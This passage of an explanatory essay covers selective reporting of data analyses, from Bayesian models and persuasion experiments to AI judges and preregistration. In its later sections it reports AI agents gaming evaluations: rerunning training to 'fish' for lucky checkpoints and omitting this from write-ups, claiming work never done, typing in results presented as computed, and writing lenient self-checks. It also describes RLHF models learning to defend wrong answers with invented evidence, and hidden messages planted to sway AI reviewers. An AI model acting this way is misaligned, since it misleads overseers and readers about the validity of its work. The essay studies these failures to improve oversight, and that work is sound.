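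The same thing can happen with robustness checks if readers know how many tests the author ran. Take 20 tests with the probabilities used above. A true claim passes 12 of them on average, and an author with 12 passes has every reason to show them all. A reader who sees exactly five can therefore conclude that the other 15 failed. Each failure multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.4/0.95, or 0.42, and 15 of them outweigh the five passes. The probability that the claim is true drops from 30% to about 20%. (The 99.4% in the table applies to an editor who learns only that the author had at least five passes.)

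The argument fails when readers don't know how many results exist, because they can't tell a failed test that the author has hidden from a test that nobody ran. Suppose a reader thinks the author was equally likely to have run five tests or 100, and sees exactly five passes. They could be five out of five, which would be overwhelming evidence for the claim, or five out of 100, which would be overwhelming evidence against it. By Bayes' theorem, the reader should conclude that the claim has about a 16% chance of being true.

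This is unfair to an author who ran only five tests and passed them all, and who usually can't prove there were no others. An author who passed five out of 100 gets too much credit. The calculation also assumes that readers think carefully about missing results, and many may not.

A reader who knows how many tests were run can sometimes learn more from a selected result than from a random one. In *Strategic Sample Selection* (2021), Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen compared the highest results from a larger sample with the same number of random results. They found that when the noise is normally distributed and adds to the true value, a reader who understands the selection is better off with the selected results. With some other noise distributions, the reader is worse off.

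The highest of many normally distributed scores is quite predictable. A single score has a standard deviation of 1, while the highest of 1,000 independent scores averages 3.24 with a standard deviation of only about 0.35. A reader who knows that there were 1,000 scores can therefore subtract 3.24 from the highest to get a fairly precise measurement. If the noise produces extreme values more often than normal noise does, the highest score can vary more than a single score, and selection then makes the measurement less precise.

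In Sekeres's example, a true claim would raise each score by about 1.9, assuming one-sided tests with normal noise. The best of 1,000 scores would then average about 5.1 for a true claim and 3.2 for a false one, so a reader who saw it could nearly always tell the two apart. A reader who was told only that at least five tests passed would learn nothing about whether the claim was true. Sekeres's model therefore loses information partly because the editor sees only passes and failures, not the size of the results.

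However, a reader who is wrong about the number of tests can badly misjudge the claim. After 1,000 tests of a false claim, the best score averages 3.2. A reader who thought the author had run only 20 tests would expect an average of 1.9 for a false claim and 3.8 for a true one, and so would judge a claim with a score of 3.2 more likely to be true. The precision also depends on the tests being independent. With the correlation of 0.8 used earlier, the standard deviation of the best score is 0.91, only slightly lower than that of one planned test.

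### How far the model applies

Sekeres calls the assumption of independent tests a failing of the analysis. Correlation slows the collapse, but it also makes several passes less convincing in the first place. In the extreme case where the tests all pass or fail together, 20 passes provide only as much evidence as one, raising the probability that the claim is true from 30% to 84% however many tests the author ran.

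Fishman and Sekeres did allow for correlation. They ordered the specifications in each paper, estimated a correlation of about 0.15 between neighbours, and concluded that 1,000 specifications are equivalent to about 849 independent ones. This seems too high for analyses of a single dataset, because their approach assumes that the correlation fades along the list even though all the specifications share one sample. In the earlier example with a constant correlation of 0.8, a search through 1,000 specifications was equivalent to only about 13 independent tests. Fishman and Sekeres also found that about 65% of the variation in test statistics lay between papers. This could reflect real differences in effect size or noise shared by a paper's specifications, and the two have very different implications for how much a search can achieve.

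The 5% pass rate for false claims is also too low for observational data, because it leaves out specification bias. At the 23.4% rate in Bruns and Ioannidis's malaria example, an author would need only about 21 independent tests, on average, to get five passes.

The model also takes the set of reasonable tests as given, but an author who proposes the set after seeing the results can leave out tests that would fail. Sekeres's remedy is for an editor to pick checks at random from the set, but the editor would then be choosing from tests the author had already selected. If the set is very broad, some tests may address a slightly different claim, and failing one of those is weak evidence against the original claim. The set may also keep growing as agents make new analyses easier to devise, which would remove the limit that a small, fixed set imposes.

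Finally, Sekeres assumes that the author starts with one hypothesis. Suppose instead that the author can try many false hypotheses, each with its own 20 tests, and submit the one that does best. The editor sees all 20 results for that hypothesis and publishes if it passed at least five tests. Any one false hypothesis has a 0.26% chance of meeting this requirement, so an author who tries 1,000 has about a 92% chance of finding at least one that does.

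A stricter rule helps a lot if the tests are independent. If the editor requires ten passes out of 20, the author would have to try about 60 million false hypotheses to have an even chance of finding one that qualifies. But if the 20 tests always pass or fail together, each false hypothesis has a 5% chance of passing them all, so the author would need to try only 14 for the same chance.

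## Why people believe a selected analysis

A careful reader asks how many analyses the author could have run and what the missing ones might show, but many people don't. Economists have worked out how much a persuader can change what these people believe, and experiments have measured how common they are.

### Choosing an interpretation after seeing the data

Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019), in *Using Models to Persuade*, describe a persuader who sees the same data as the audience and can only offer an interpretation of them. An estate agent does this when she tells buyers that prices in a neighbourhood are high because of the schools.

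The audience begins with a prior belief about some unknown quantity and a default interpretation of the data. In mathematical terms, an interpretation is a likelihood function, which gives the probability of the data for each possible value of the unknown. The audience adopts the persuader's interpretation if

Pr(data | persuader's interpretation) ≥ Pr(data | default interpretation),

where both probabilities are averages over the prior belief. It then updates its belief by Bayes' theorem, using whichever interpretation won. In other words, people accept the story that makes what happened look least surprising.

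In their main example, an investor is deciding whether to back an entrepreneur whose first two startups failed and whose next three succeeded. The investor initially considers every success probability between 0 and 1 equally likely. By default, she assumes the same probability governed all five startups, and in the example she is right. The persuader wants her to invest, so he tells her "this time is different" and only the recent startups count. If *K* startups count and *S* of them succeeded, her forecast for the next one is (*S* + 1)/(*K* + 2).

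Schwartzstein and Sunderam give the results for all five startups and for the last three. The other rows follow from the same formulas.

| Startups that count | Forecast for the next startup | Probability of the observed record |
|---|---|---|
| All five (the truth) | 57% | 1.7% |
| Last four | 67% | 2.5% |
| Last three | 80% | 8.3% |
| Last two | 75% | 2.8% |
| Last one | 67% | 1.7% |

The persuader picks the last three, which gives the highest forecast and the best fit. The record is five times as probable under his story as under the truth, so the investor adopts his story.

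Her mistake is to treat this story as the only alternative. The persuader could have placed the break at any of four points. If she had considered all four equally likely beforehand, the average probability of the record across them would be 3.8%, so the evidence for a break somewhere would be about 2.3 to 1, not 5 to 1. Her forecast would then be 70% if she had initially given a break a 50% chance, or 61% if she had given it a 10% chance, which is close to the correct 57%.

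The example does not depend on an unusual record. Five startups can produce 32 possible records. Even if the success probability never changes, some story about a break fits better than the truth 57% of the time. In 30% of cases, a better-fitting story also raises the forecast, which is what this persuader needs.

Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that the audience ignores the persuader's freedom to choose a story after seeing the data. They defend this partly by noting that even social scientists often fail to appreciate the dangers of data mining. They also assume that people can judge an interpretation but can't come up with one, much as most people can tell whether a joke is funny without being able to write it.

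### How far the audience can move

The need to fit the data does limit the persuader. By Bayes' theorem, the audience's belief in any particular value changes by the factor

Pr(data | that value) / Pr(data).

The numerator can't exceed 1, so no belief can grow by a factor of more than 1/Pr(data). An interpretation can therefore change beliefs a great deal only if it makes the data look improbable, and then people may keep their default interpretation instead.

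Schwartzstein and Sunderam illustrate the limit with an investor called Pat, who thinks 20% of actively managed funds are good. By default, he believes that a good fund has a 75% chance of high returns in a given year and a bad fund has a 25% chance, so he expects 35% of funds to have high returns. When he sees a fund with high returns, his belief that it is good rises to 43%, which is below the 50% he needs to invest.

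A broker could tell Pat that only good funds ever have high returns. But then just 20% of funds would have them, which fits the data worse than Pat's default explanation, and he finds the claim too good to believe. The broker does better by claiming that every good fund has high returns and so do 18.75% of bad ones. This fits as well as the default and raises Pat's belief that the fund is good to 57%, so he invests. If Pat had started out thinking that only 10% of funds were good, the broker could not have raised his belief above 33%.

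The limit is much looser when the data are noisy, because even the true interpretation fits them badly. The entrepreneur's record has only a 1.7% probability under the true interpretation, so beliefs can grow by a factor of 60. If the investor will consider any interpretation, the persuader can get her to forecast a 99% probability of success.

More data can make a selected analysis more persuasive. Schwartzstein and Sunderam distinguish data that the audience can interpret in only one way from data open to many interpretations. Enough data of the first kind defeats any false story. But if the audience is open to any interpretation of the second kind, enough of it lets a persuader induce any belief that the first kind hasn't ruled out. A large survey with hundreds of loosely defined variables seems closer to the second kind.

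Stock charts are an extreme case. Schwartzstein and Sunderam show two analyses of Amazon's share price in January 2019, one in favor of buying and the other in favor of betting on a fall. The argument for buying was that the price had reached a "support" level, below which it was unlikely to drop. The analyst could choose that level after seeing the prices, and Schwartzstein and Sunderam calculate that the data were four times as probable under the support story as under a random walk.

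The theory applies only loosely to a selected statistical analysis. In the theory, the audience has the data and can compare how well two interpretations explain them, but readers of a research paper usually see only the specification the author chose. Requiring an analysis to fit the data may also do little to limit that choice. Two regressions with different controls can fit about equally well but give different estimates of the effect, because they depend on different assumptions about causes and the data can't show which is right.

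*Causal Persuasion* (2026) comes closer to that situation. In its theory, a sender persuades a receiver, who already has a causal explanation, by choosing which variables to reveal. If one thing does cause another, the sender can convince the receiver by revealing at most two more variables, provided enough suitable variables exist. But the paper also constructs cases in which a sender uses extra variables to replace one wrong explanation with another. One such tactic, which it calls "persuasion by nitpicking", fails if the receiver can already tell from the available data that the causation runs the other way.

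### What competition cures

In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory, letting someone with the opposite interest analyse the same data stops either side from exaggerating, but it doesn't lead the audience to the truth.

Suppose a second persuader wants the investor not to back the entrepreneur. A story that moves her far from her prior belief fits the record less well than one that moves her less, so each persuader can beat the other's story with a more moderate one. If she is open to every story, this continues until the winning story makes the record look inevitable. A record that looks inevitable gives her no reason to change her forecast, so she returns to her original 50%. The correct forecast was 57%, so competition has made her ignore real evidence. If she accepts a narrower range of stories, her forecast moves towards 50% but may not reach it.

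Schwartzstein and Sunderam suggest that this may help explain why beliefs on subjects such as climate change seem so hard to change, although experiments have found that a single short conversation can change people's political views. A lone persuader has no rival offering a different story, and several persuaders who all want the same conclusion don't restrain one another either. This matters if most of the people able to analyse a dataset would benefit from a positive result.

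If an honest opponent simply explains the true interpretation, the persuader can still get the investor to 99%, because the truth fits the record so poorly. The opponent can do better with a story that leads to the correct forecast but makes the record seem much less accidental than it was. One such story fits 29 times better than the truth, and the persuader can then get the investor only to 76%. Honest analysts are therefore at a disadvantage. Schwartzstein and Sunderam give the example of a climate scientist who feels obliged to mention that some of the variation in temperature is probably noise.

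Persuaders also benefit from speaking to people separately. Suppose the broker must also convince Oscar, who thinks that 40% of funds are good and that past returns are unrelated to quality. Oscar expects high returns from 64% of funds, so he will accept only a story in which high returns are at least that common. The strongest such story persuades Oscar, but it leaves Pat only 38% confident that the fund is good, less than he was without any persuasion. No single public story would get both to invest, but telling each a different story in private would. AI analysts make it easy to prepare a different analysis of the same data for each reader.

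A persuader who has to speak before the data arrive still has some of this freedom. Aina's *Tailored Stories* studies a sender who offers a receiver several interpretations before knowing what she will observe. The receiver later adopts the one that best fits what she sees, so the sender can influence her by preparing a story for each possible outcome.

### Do people correct for what they aren't shown?

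These theories assume a naive audience. Enke (2020) tested this assumption most clearly in *What You See Is All There Is*, with experiments at the University of Bonn in which participants knew exactly how a computer selected the evidence.

The computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants earned more the closer their estimate was to the average of the six. They first saw one of the numbers and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. If they guessed above, the computer showed them all the remaining numbers over 100, and if there were fewer than three, it added lower ones to make three. It did the reverse if they guessed below. Participants had to answer questions about this rule correctly before they could start.

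In one task, the first number was 150 and the computer then showed 110, 150 and 110. The four visible numbers average 130. But there were six numbers, and someone who had guessed "above" could work out that the two missing ones were below 100 and therefore averaged 70 in expectation. The best estimate was

(150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70) / 6 = 110.

A control group of 38 people saw the same four numbers plus two 70s in place of the hidden ones, so they had the same information without having to infer anything. Their average answer was 109.8. The 74 people who had to remember the hidden numbers averaged 119.4, about halfway between the right answer and the average of the numbers they could see.

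Enke put all eight tasks on a common scale, where 0 means full correction for the hidden numbers and 1 means ignoring them completely. Selection raised the average score by 0.4 to 0.6, depending on the statistical method. Answers were noisy, and only 53% of participants followed one approach reasonably consistently. Of those, 87% either corrected fully or didn't correct at all, so few made the partial correction that the average suggests.

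Most participants could do the necessary arithmetic. When Enke asked directly for the expected average of numbers above or below 100, almost 80% got it right. The hidden numbers apparently just didn't occur to many of them, and three further experiments support this explanation:

- When the computer hid numbers at random, so that there was no bias to correct, people still tended to average only the visible ones and ignore what they knew about the rest.
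- When the visible numbers were harder to average, or there were more of them, neglect rose by 0.2 to 0.3, although working out the hidden numbers was no harder.
- When the screen carried a one-line hint to pay attention to the numbers not shown, average neglect fell from 0.5 to 0.3 and the median from 0.5 to 0.1.

The second result is discouraging for anyone reading a statistical paper, since following regressions takes far more effort than averaging four numbers. Unlike Enke's participants, readers also usually don't know the total number of results or the rule for hiding them.

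Experience did not help his participants. One group completed six practice tasks and learned the true average after each pair, but afterwards neglected the hidden numbers just as much. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, are somewhat more optimistic about feedback. In their game, one player had private information and could reveal it to another or stay silent. The informed players revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, whereas the classic disclosure argument predicts that suspicion of silence makes them reveal nearly everything. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they received repeated feedback. The informed players had fairly accurate beliefs about how receivers would respond, and those who withheld more were acting on those beliefs.

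In Enke's experiment, a computer made the selection by a fixed rule. In Jin, Luca and Martin's, many people weren't suspicious enough even though the selection was made by another person who had a reason to hide something.

People make similar errors with verbal evidence. In *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) gave some participants the arguments for one side of a legal dispute and gave others, called jurors, the arguments for both. Everyone then predicted how many jurors would favour the plaintiff. Participants who had seen one side leaned towards it in their predictions, and were more confident but generally less accurate than those who had seen both. They had an obvious reason to discount what they had read, because they knew that a legal dispute has two sides. The extra confidence is a particular concern for selected analyses, because results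 that all agree may seem more convincing than a complete but mixed set.

Selection neglect can be worse when the people doing the selecting are good at it. In *Everyday Econometricians*, Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024) had participants in an investment game learn from other people's outcomes. Participants showed strong selection neglect, and the bias was more severe when the other people were more sophisticated. It was milder when different people's information was more closely correlated, which leaves less room for the visible outcomes to differ from the rest. Correlated specifications likewise leave less room for a selected result to differ from the others.

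### Selected statistics in advertisements

Of these studies, *Selection Neglect in Mutual Fund Advertisements* (Koehler and Mercer, 2009) is the closest to selective reporting of data analyses. It first looked at which funds companies advertise, and found that the median advertised fund ranked somewhere between the 79th and 100th percentile for performance. A company that runs many funds will have some that did well by luck, so it can advertise strong results without inventing any figures.

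Koehler and Mercer then tested how people respond to such advertisements. Both novice investors and financial professionals treated the figures as if nobody had selected them, unless the advertisement made the selection obvious. In a third study, a simple cue about the larger set of funds corrected the bias for a large, well-known company, although people's skill in statistical reasoning also mattered. Koehler and Mercer conclude that people understand selection well enough but tend not to think about the set the results came from. This conclusion agrees with Enke's findings.

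None of these experiments measured how strongly people believed a statistical analysis that someone had picked from a larger set. The expert review in the persona study by Miao and colleagues came close, because each analysis was one of 100 that an agent had run. But the reviewers judged whether the method was sound. The review did not test how much they believed the result, or whether hearing about the other 99 analyses would have changed their minds.

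The claim that readers take selected analyses at face value is therefore an inference from studies of number games, legal arguments and advertisements. The inference seems reasonable for most readers but is less certain for journal referees, who know about p-hacking and often ask for more checks. However, the professionals in Koehler and Mercer's study presumably also knew that companies advertise their best funds.

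### False claims and selected facts in AI persuasion

Research on persuasion by AI has mostly studied conversation, not data analysis. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people discuss politics with 19 language models, some trained to persuade, across 707 issues. Training for persuasion made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions on how to persuade made them up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual and using larger models mattered less.

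The methods that made the models more persuasive worked largely by getting them to supply more information. Hackenburg and colleagues also checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims and found that these methods made the claims less accurate.

This evidence is about false claims, which are a different problem from selected ones. A chatbot that cited ten real studies in favour of a policy and left out ten against it would get a perfect score for accuracy. The chatbots were arguing for a position, so they probably selected many of their true claims, but an accuracy score doesn't show how much of the persuasion came from that selection. The fund advertisements and Enke's experiment involved selection without falsehood, but they used a few numbers and no conversation.

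Someone can check a false claim by looking up the fact, or a false p-value by rerunning the code, but a selected p-value would pass both checks. If people respond to the amount of factual detail, as these results suggest, an AI analyst could supply plenty of it without stating anything false, by running dozens of real tests and accurately describing only the favourable ones.

### When people resist

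In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory, people are harder to persuade when they hold strong prior beliefs, as the more pessimistic version of Pat did. Those beliefs also make them slow to accept a surprising result that is true. People are also harder to persuade when their default explanation fits the data well. Nobody could convince American drivers that red lights mean go, because the usual explanation accounts for nearly everything they see.

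People also discount sources with something to gain, but Schwartzstein and Sunderam cite several studies suggesting that the discount is too small. Their main results still held when they extended their theory to audiences that demand a better fit from biased persuaders. In the entrepreneur example, suppose the investor accepts an interested persuader's story only if it makes the record at least five times as probable as her default does. The story about the last three startups just passes. If she is open to any interpretation, the persuader can still raise her forecast to 96% under this test, compared with 99% without it.

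Demanding a tenfold better fit would keep her from being misled by the story about the last three startups. But she would also reject that story if the entrepreneur really had improved after the second failure, because the record and the fit would be the same.

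## Searching for a judge's approval and what the judge cannot see

A person or AI system that has run many analyses can keep the one that a judge rates highest. The judge may be a user who asks for new versions until one looks right, or a second AI model that scores each draft. Most judges catch some errors, but they also respond to things unrelated to whether an analysis is right.

### How selection divides its gain

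A simple model writes the judge's rating of an analysis as

rating = *V* + *P*.

*V* is validity, meaning how well the analysis answers the question. *P* is persuasiveness, meaning everything else that affects the rating, such as fluent writing, a small p-value or a conclusion the judge was hoping for. Suppose both are measured relative to the average analysis and are independent and normally distributed, with variances *v* and *p*. The rating then has a standard deviation of √(*v* + *p*). The highest of *N* independent ratings averages *m*_N × √(*v* + *p*), where *m*_N is again the expected highest of *N* standard normal scores (3.24 for 1,000).

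With normal distributions, validity's expected share of a high rating equals its share of the variance, *v*/(*v* + *p*). Multiplying the two expressions gives

gain in validity = *m*_N × *v* / √(*v* + *p*),

gain in persuasiveness = *m*_N × *p* / √(*v* + *p*).

The table shows the gains from choosing the best of 1,000 analyses, in standard deviations of validity.

| Variance of persuasiveness, relative to validity | Gain in validity | Gain in persuasiveness |
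|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 2.9 | 0.7 |
| Equal | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Four times | 1.4 | 5.8 |
| 25 times | 0.6 | 15.9 |

Selection by a partly competent judge therefore still helps on average. Even when persuasiveness has four times the variance of validity, the analysis chosen from 1,000 is less valid than a typical one only about one time in 20. But an analyst then needs about 1,000 analyses to gain 1.4 in validity, compared with about 30 when the variances are equal.

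The rating also becomes a poor guide to quality. In the case with four times the variance, the winner's rating is 7.2 above average, and only 1.4 of that comes from validity. Anyone who takes the rating at face value will be far too confident in the analysis, although the search did improve it.

If all the analyses are about equally sound, selecting one of them can hardly improve validity and favors persuasiveness almost entirely. The persona study was fairly close to this case, since reviewers passed most of the analyses on both sides of each question.

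The benefit can disappear if valid analyses tend to be less persuasive. This seems plausible, because a careful analyst may report wider confidence intervals and more caveats. If *V* and *P* have covariance *c*, the gain in validity becomes

*m*_N × (*v* + *c*) / √(*v* + *p* + 2*c*).

When persuasiveness has four times the variance of validity and the correlation between them is −0.5, choosing the best-rated analysis gives no average gain in validity. At −0.7, the best-rated of 1,000 analyses is on average 0.9 standard deviations less valid than a typical one, so picking at random would be better. If the variances are equal, choosing the best-rated analysis improves validity on average at any correlation above −1.

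Rare but extremely persuasive analyses can also remove the benefit of searching. Suppose persuasiveness follows a Cauchy distribution, in which half of all values lie between −1 and 1 but a few are enormous. The largest of 1,000 values is typically in the hundreds, so validity hardly affects which analysis is selected. For large *N*, the average gain in validity is about 2π/*N*, so it falls with more searching, from 0.06 standard deviations with 100 analyses to 0.006 with 1,000.

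This is an extreme case, and a judge who scores out of ten cannot produce it exactly. But a trick that always earns full marks has a similar effect, because the search then rewards finding it.

### Training for approval

Developers often apply the same kind of pressure when they train a model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a language model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the developer adjusts the language model so that its outputs get higher predicted ratings.

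Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes answers better or only more convincing. They trained one small model to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice, and another to write programs. They recruited 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience, who had ten minutes to judge each program. The judges did not know whether an output came from before or after the training.

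| Task and source of ratings | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings collected for this task | 6.0 points | 42.9% and 58.5% | 41.0% and 65.1% |
| Questions, general ratings from a chatbot comparison site | 9.4 points | 40.8% and 48.2% | 46.7% and 70.2% |
| Programs, simulated ratings | 14.3 points | 31.3% and 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

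The models' answers became barely more accurate. In the ratings collected for this task, the readers ended up doing worse than chance. The trained model had learned to defend wrong answers with cherry-picked or invented evidence and with consistent but false arguments.

The programming result shows the mechanism most clearly. Wen and colleagues had noticed that people usually tried a program on only two or three simple inputs, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. The model learned to write programs that passed the tests people tended to write but failed others. The programs were also harder to read and contained fewer of the common mistakes people check for.

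In terms of the formula, nearly all the gain was in persuasiveness. This may be partly because the models had only about seven billion parameters, which left them little room to improve validity on these tasks. The judges were also short of time. The size of the effect is probably a poor guide to current models, but a stronger model could exploit the same weakness in the judges.

### Choosing among finished experiments

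More recent work studies AI systems that run a whole research project and decide which experiment to report. In machine learning, researchers fit a model to training data, compare versions on a validation set, and keep a test set for one final measurement. If they choose a version by its test score, that score tends to be too high.

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, examined two such systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Both use a language model to rate candidate experiments and pick the best, and this judge has access to the test scores. Luo and colleagues took five candidates from each of 20 projects, selecting ones that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then reversed the test scores, so that the candidate with the best training score had the worst test score, and had the systems choose again.

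With the original scores, The AI Scientist v2 picked the best-trained candidate in 82% of 200 trials and never picked the worst-trained. After the reversal, it picked the best-trained candidate 31.5% of the time and the worst-trained 49% of the time. Agent Laboratory was less sensitive. It picked the best-trained candidate 78.5% of the time before the reversal and 43.5% after, and the worst-trained 1% of the time before and 10% after.

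The experiment shows what the judges respond to, but not how much they inflate published scores. It used a test set of 10,000 examples. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is 0.4 percentage points, so the best of five equally good candidates would look only about half a point better than it is. With 200 test examples and 100 candidates, it would look about seven points better if the candidates' errors were independent.

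AI agents have also exploited this kind of noise knowingly. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an evaluation in which the research group Epoch AI asked two agents, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to invent a better way to train a language model. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. The benchmark was a technique from a recent paper that neither had seen. Both agents made little progress and began to repeat nearly identical training runs and keep the luckier results.

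Their transcripts show that both recognised this would falsely raise their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human technique's improvement. That fell to 15% after Epoch AI excluded the gains from reruns and allowed for slower training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

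The write-ups also described the agents' methods in detail without making clear that the methods had little effect or already existed. Owen and Bye note that these descriptions were not directly untrue. A later model, GPT-6 Astra, scored higher by partly rebuilding the published technique, which had probably been in its training data. Its write-up did not mention the source. This evidence comes from a single research problem, so it doesn't show how common such behaviour is.

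### What a finished paper does not show

A judge can rate only what it sees. Reviewers usually see just the finished paper, so they may miss a fault if the evidence for it is outside the paper.

| Fault | Example | What a reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Error visible in the paper | A p-value that doesn't match the reported test statistic | The paper |
| Error visible only in the files | An accuracy figure taken from a different experiment | The code, data and logs |
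| Selection among sound analyses | The best of 40 similar runs, described accurately | A record of the other runs |

Software can already catch some errors in the first row. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) cites statcheck, a program that recalculated about 250,000 p-values in psychology papers and found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers.

Errors in the files seem to be very common in papers written by AI agents. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) asked ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, to propose follow-ups to 15 of their own papers. Nine agents attempted each follow-up, producing 135 papers. The agents were told which standards to meet, including that every number had to trace back to a log. An AI judge, GPT-6-Astra, then checked each paper against the agent's code and logs four times, and each item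 had to pass three of the four checks.

None of the 135 papers met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check. Many had several faults:

- In 90, the paper did not match the code.
- In 85, reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence.
- In 68, the agent claimed to have completed work that it had not.
- In 2, the agent had typed results into the code and presented them as computed.

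A reviewer who had only the paper could not have confirmed that it did not match the code. The agents' own checks did not help much either. In one project, Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four out of the program that launched the runs. It then built its completeness check from the same incomplete list, and the check reported that all 41 runs had finished. Lee and colleagues inspected the records of 64 submissions and found similarly lenient self-checking in 58.

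Newer agents did much better. GPT-6-Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four, while the other six agents never passed. A single failed item was enough to fail a paper, but lowering the requirement to 90% of the items would have raised the number of passing papers only from 21 to 31.

The figure of 114 also depends on the judge. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues regraded 30 of the papers with another company's model, it passed twice as many. It ranked the companies' agents in the same order, so there is no clear sign that GPT-6-Astra favoured its own work, although 30 papers are too few to rule this out. Lee and colleagues did compare their judge with human experts, and it agreed with all 41 of the experts' criticisms about whether a paper had achieved its goal. But the comparison started from the experts' criticisms, so it could not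 show when the judge found faults that weren't there, and it did not test the integrity verdicts separately.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues manually traced 256 numerical claims from 18 of the papers. About four in five of the numbers they found to be unsupported were in the agent's files, but came from a different experiment, metric or run. Searching the files for a reported number is therefore a poor check. It accepted 87% to 95% of these misattributed numbers.

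Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that also checks whether the text around a number matches the number's source. People judged 78 of the 85 claims it certified to be traceable. But it certified only 23% of all claims, and most of the rest were traceable too, so its failure to certify a claim is weak evidence of an error.

### How much the logs help

Luo and colleagues measured how much seeing a project's logs and code helps a reviewer detect faults. For each of four faults, they assembled a set of 200 AI-run projects, half of which had the fault, and had an AI auditor say which ones were affected. The auditor was right 51% of the time with the paper alone, about the same as guessing, and 74% of the time with the logs and code. For some faults, the researchers had to insert the errors themselves because the AI systems rarely made them. The auditor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, is also an older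 model.

One of the four faults was selecting results by their test scores. The auditor detected this fault in 32% of affected projects when it saw only the paper, and in 67% when it also saw the files. It wrongly flagged 25% and 27% of clean projects, respectively. If half of all submissions had this fault and a journal rejected every paper the auditor flagged, the share of accepted papers that were clean would rise from 50% to 52% with the paper alone, and to 69% with the files as well.

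Even that improvement depends on authors having only one attempt. Suppose authors search for a favourable verdict as well as a favourable analysis, submitting each project up to five times with small changes, and the auditor's mistakes are independent each time. About 86% of the faulty projects would eventually pass, along with nearly all the clean ones, and the clean share of approved projects would fall back to 54%.

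In practice, an AI judge would repeat some of its mistakes from run to run, but its verdicts on the same paper do sometimes change. Lee and colleagues had two judges grade the same 52 submissions four times. GPT-6-Astra gave inconsistent integrity verdicts on 13% of them and Claude Opus 5.5 on 31%. An author with access to the judge could resubmit one of these papers unchanged until it passed.

Authors can also manipulate AI reviewers directly. The Science News article *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (Ananya, 2026) describes peer review as in crisis and AI as a possible solution with its own problems. Luo and colleagues cite a report that researchers have hidden messages to AI reviewers in their papers, and a study that found this quite effective at getting favourable reviews. Such messages can defeat selection by rating because they raise a bad paper's score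 as easily as a good one's.

AI reviewers can misjudge a paper's quality even when nobody is trying to manipulate them. In Lee and colleagues' study, one scientist complained that a paper summarised earlier work without explaining how it had motivated the new method. The AI judge had rated the same aspect as substantive, with high confidence, because the paper compared its method with several others. The judge's verdicts matched about 80% of the major weaknesses that experts raised and that its checklist covered, but only 69% of their comments on scientific quality and impact.

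### Human reviewers with AI help

People with the original data and code can find many errors, but AI assistance has not always helped them. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams at seven one-day events. Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results from a published social science paper, look for coding errors and propose up to two robustness checks. The organisers had already found errors in the papers but had not made them public. Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as an assistant, and some let ChatGPT lead with minimal human input.

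The teams without AI reproduced 94% of the results, the assisted teams 91% and the AI-led teams 37%. The AI-led teams also found fewer errors, proposed weaker robustness checks and took longer. These events took place between February and November 2024, and Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues call the AI-led result a lower bound on what AI can do. The agents that Kohler and colleagues tested in 2026 were far more capable, but they had a different task, so the success rates aren't directly comparable.

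The comparison between the first two groups may remain relevant for longer. ChatGPT brought no measurable benefit, and the teams with it found significantly fewer major coding errors than the teams without it. The experiment doesn't establish why. People may have trusted the AI too readily, or spent time on it instead of reading the code. A better assistant might reverse the result by finding more errors itself, but people might also check its work less.

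Even the best of these teams would have struggled to detect selection, because they worked from the authors' replication packages, which normally contain only the analyses the authors decided to keep.

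## What preregistration fixes in advance and what it leaves open

Reviewers can rarely recover analyses that an author has discarded. In preregistration, the researcher makes a public, dated record of the study before seeing the results, so readers can later compare that record with the paper. This prevents more selection when the record is detailed and the researcher could not already have analysed the data.

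### From a registry entry to a registered report

The simplest form of preregistration is an entry in a public registry. The American Economic Association's registry for randomised trials collects basic information such as the primary outcomes. An entry makes it harder to hide an entire trial or to swap its main outcome for another. It does little to prevent specification search, because a researcher who registered "health outcomes" can still choose the measure, the controls and the model after seeing the results.

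A pre-analysis plan also fixes the hypotheses, the outcome variables, the rules for cleaning the data and the exact regressions. If the plan is complete and the researcher reports everything in it, there are no analysis choices left to make after seeing the data, and the p-values have their usual meaning. Psychologists generally assume that a preregistered study has such a plan. In economics the plan is optional, and only about half of those who register a trial attach one.

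Even a perfect plan does not oblige anyone to publish a disappointing result. Registered reports address this by starting peer review before the study. As the Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that registered reports are associated with greater research rigor* describes it, reviewers first judge the question and the proposed methods. If they approve, the journal promises to publish the findings whatever they are. After the study, reviewers check only whether the authors followed the plan and interpreted the results responsibly. Authors have much less reason to look for a significant result, and editors can't reject the paper for lacking one.

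### The evidence from research with people

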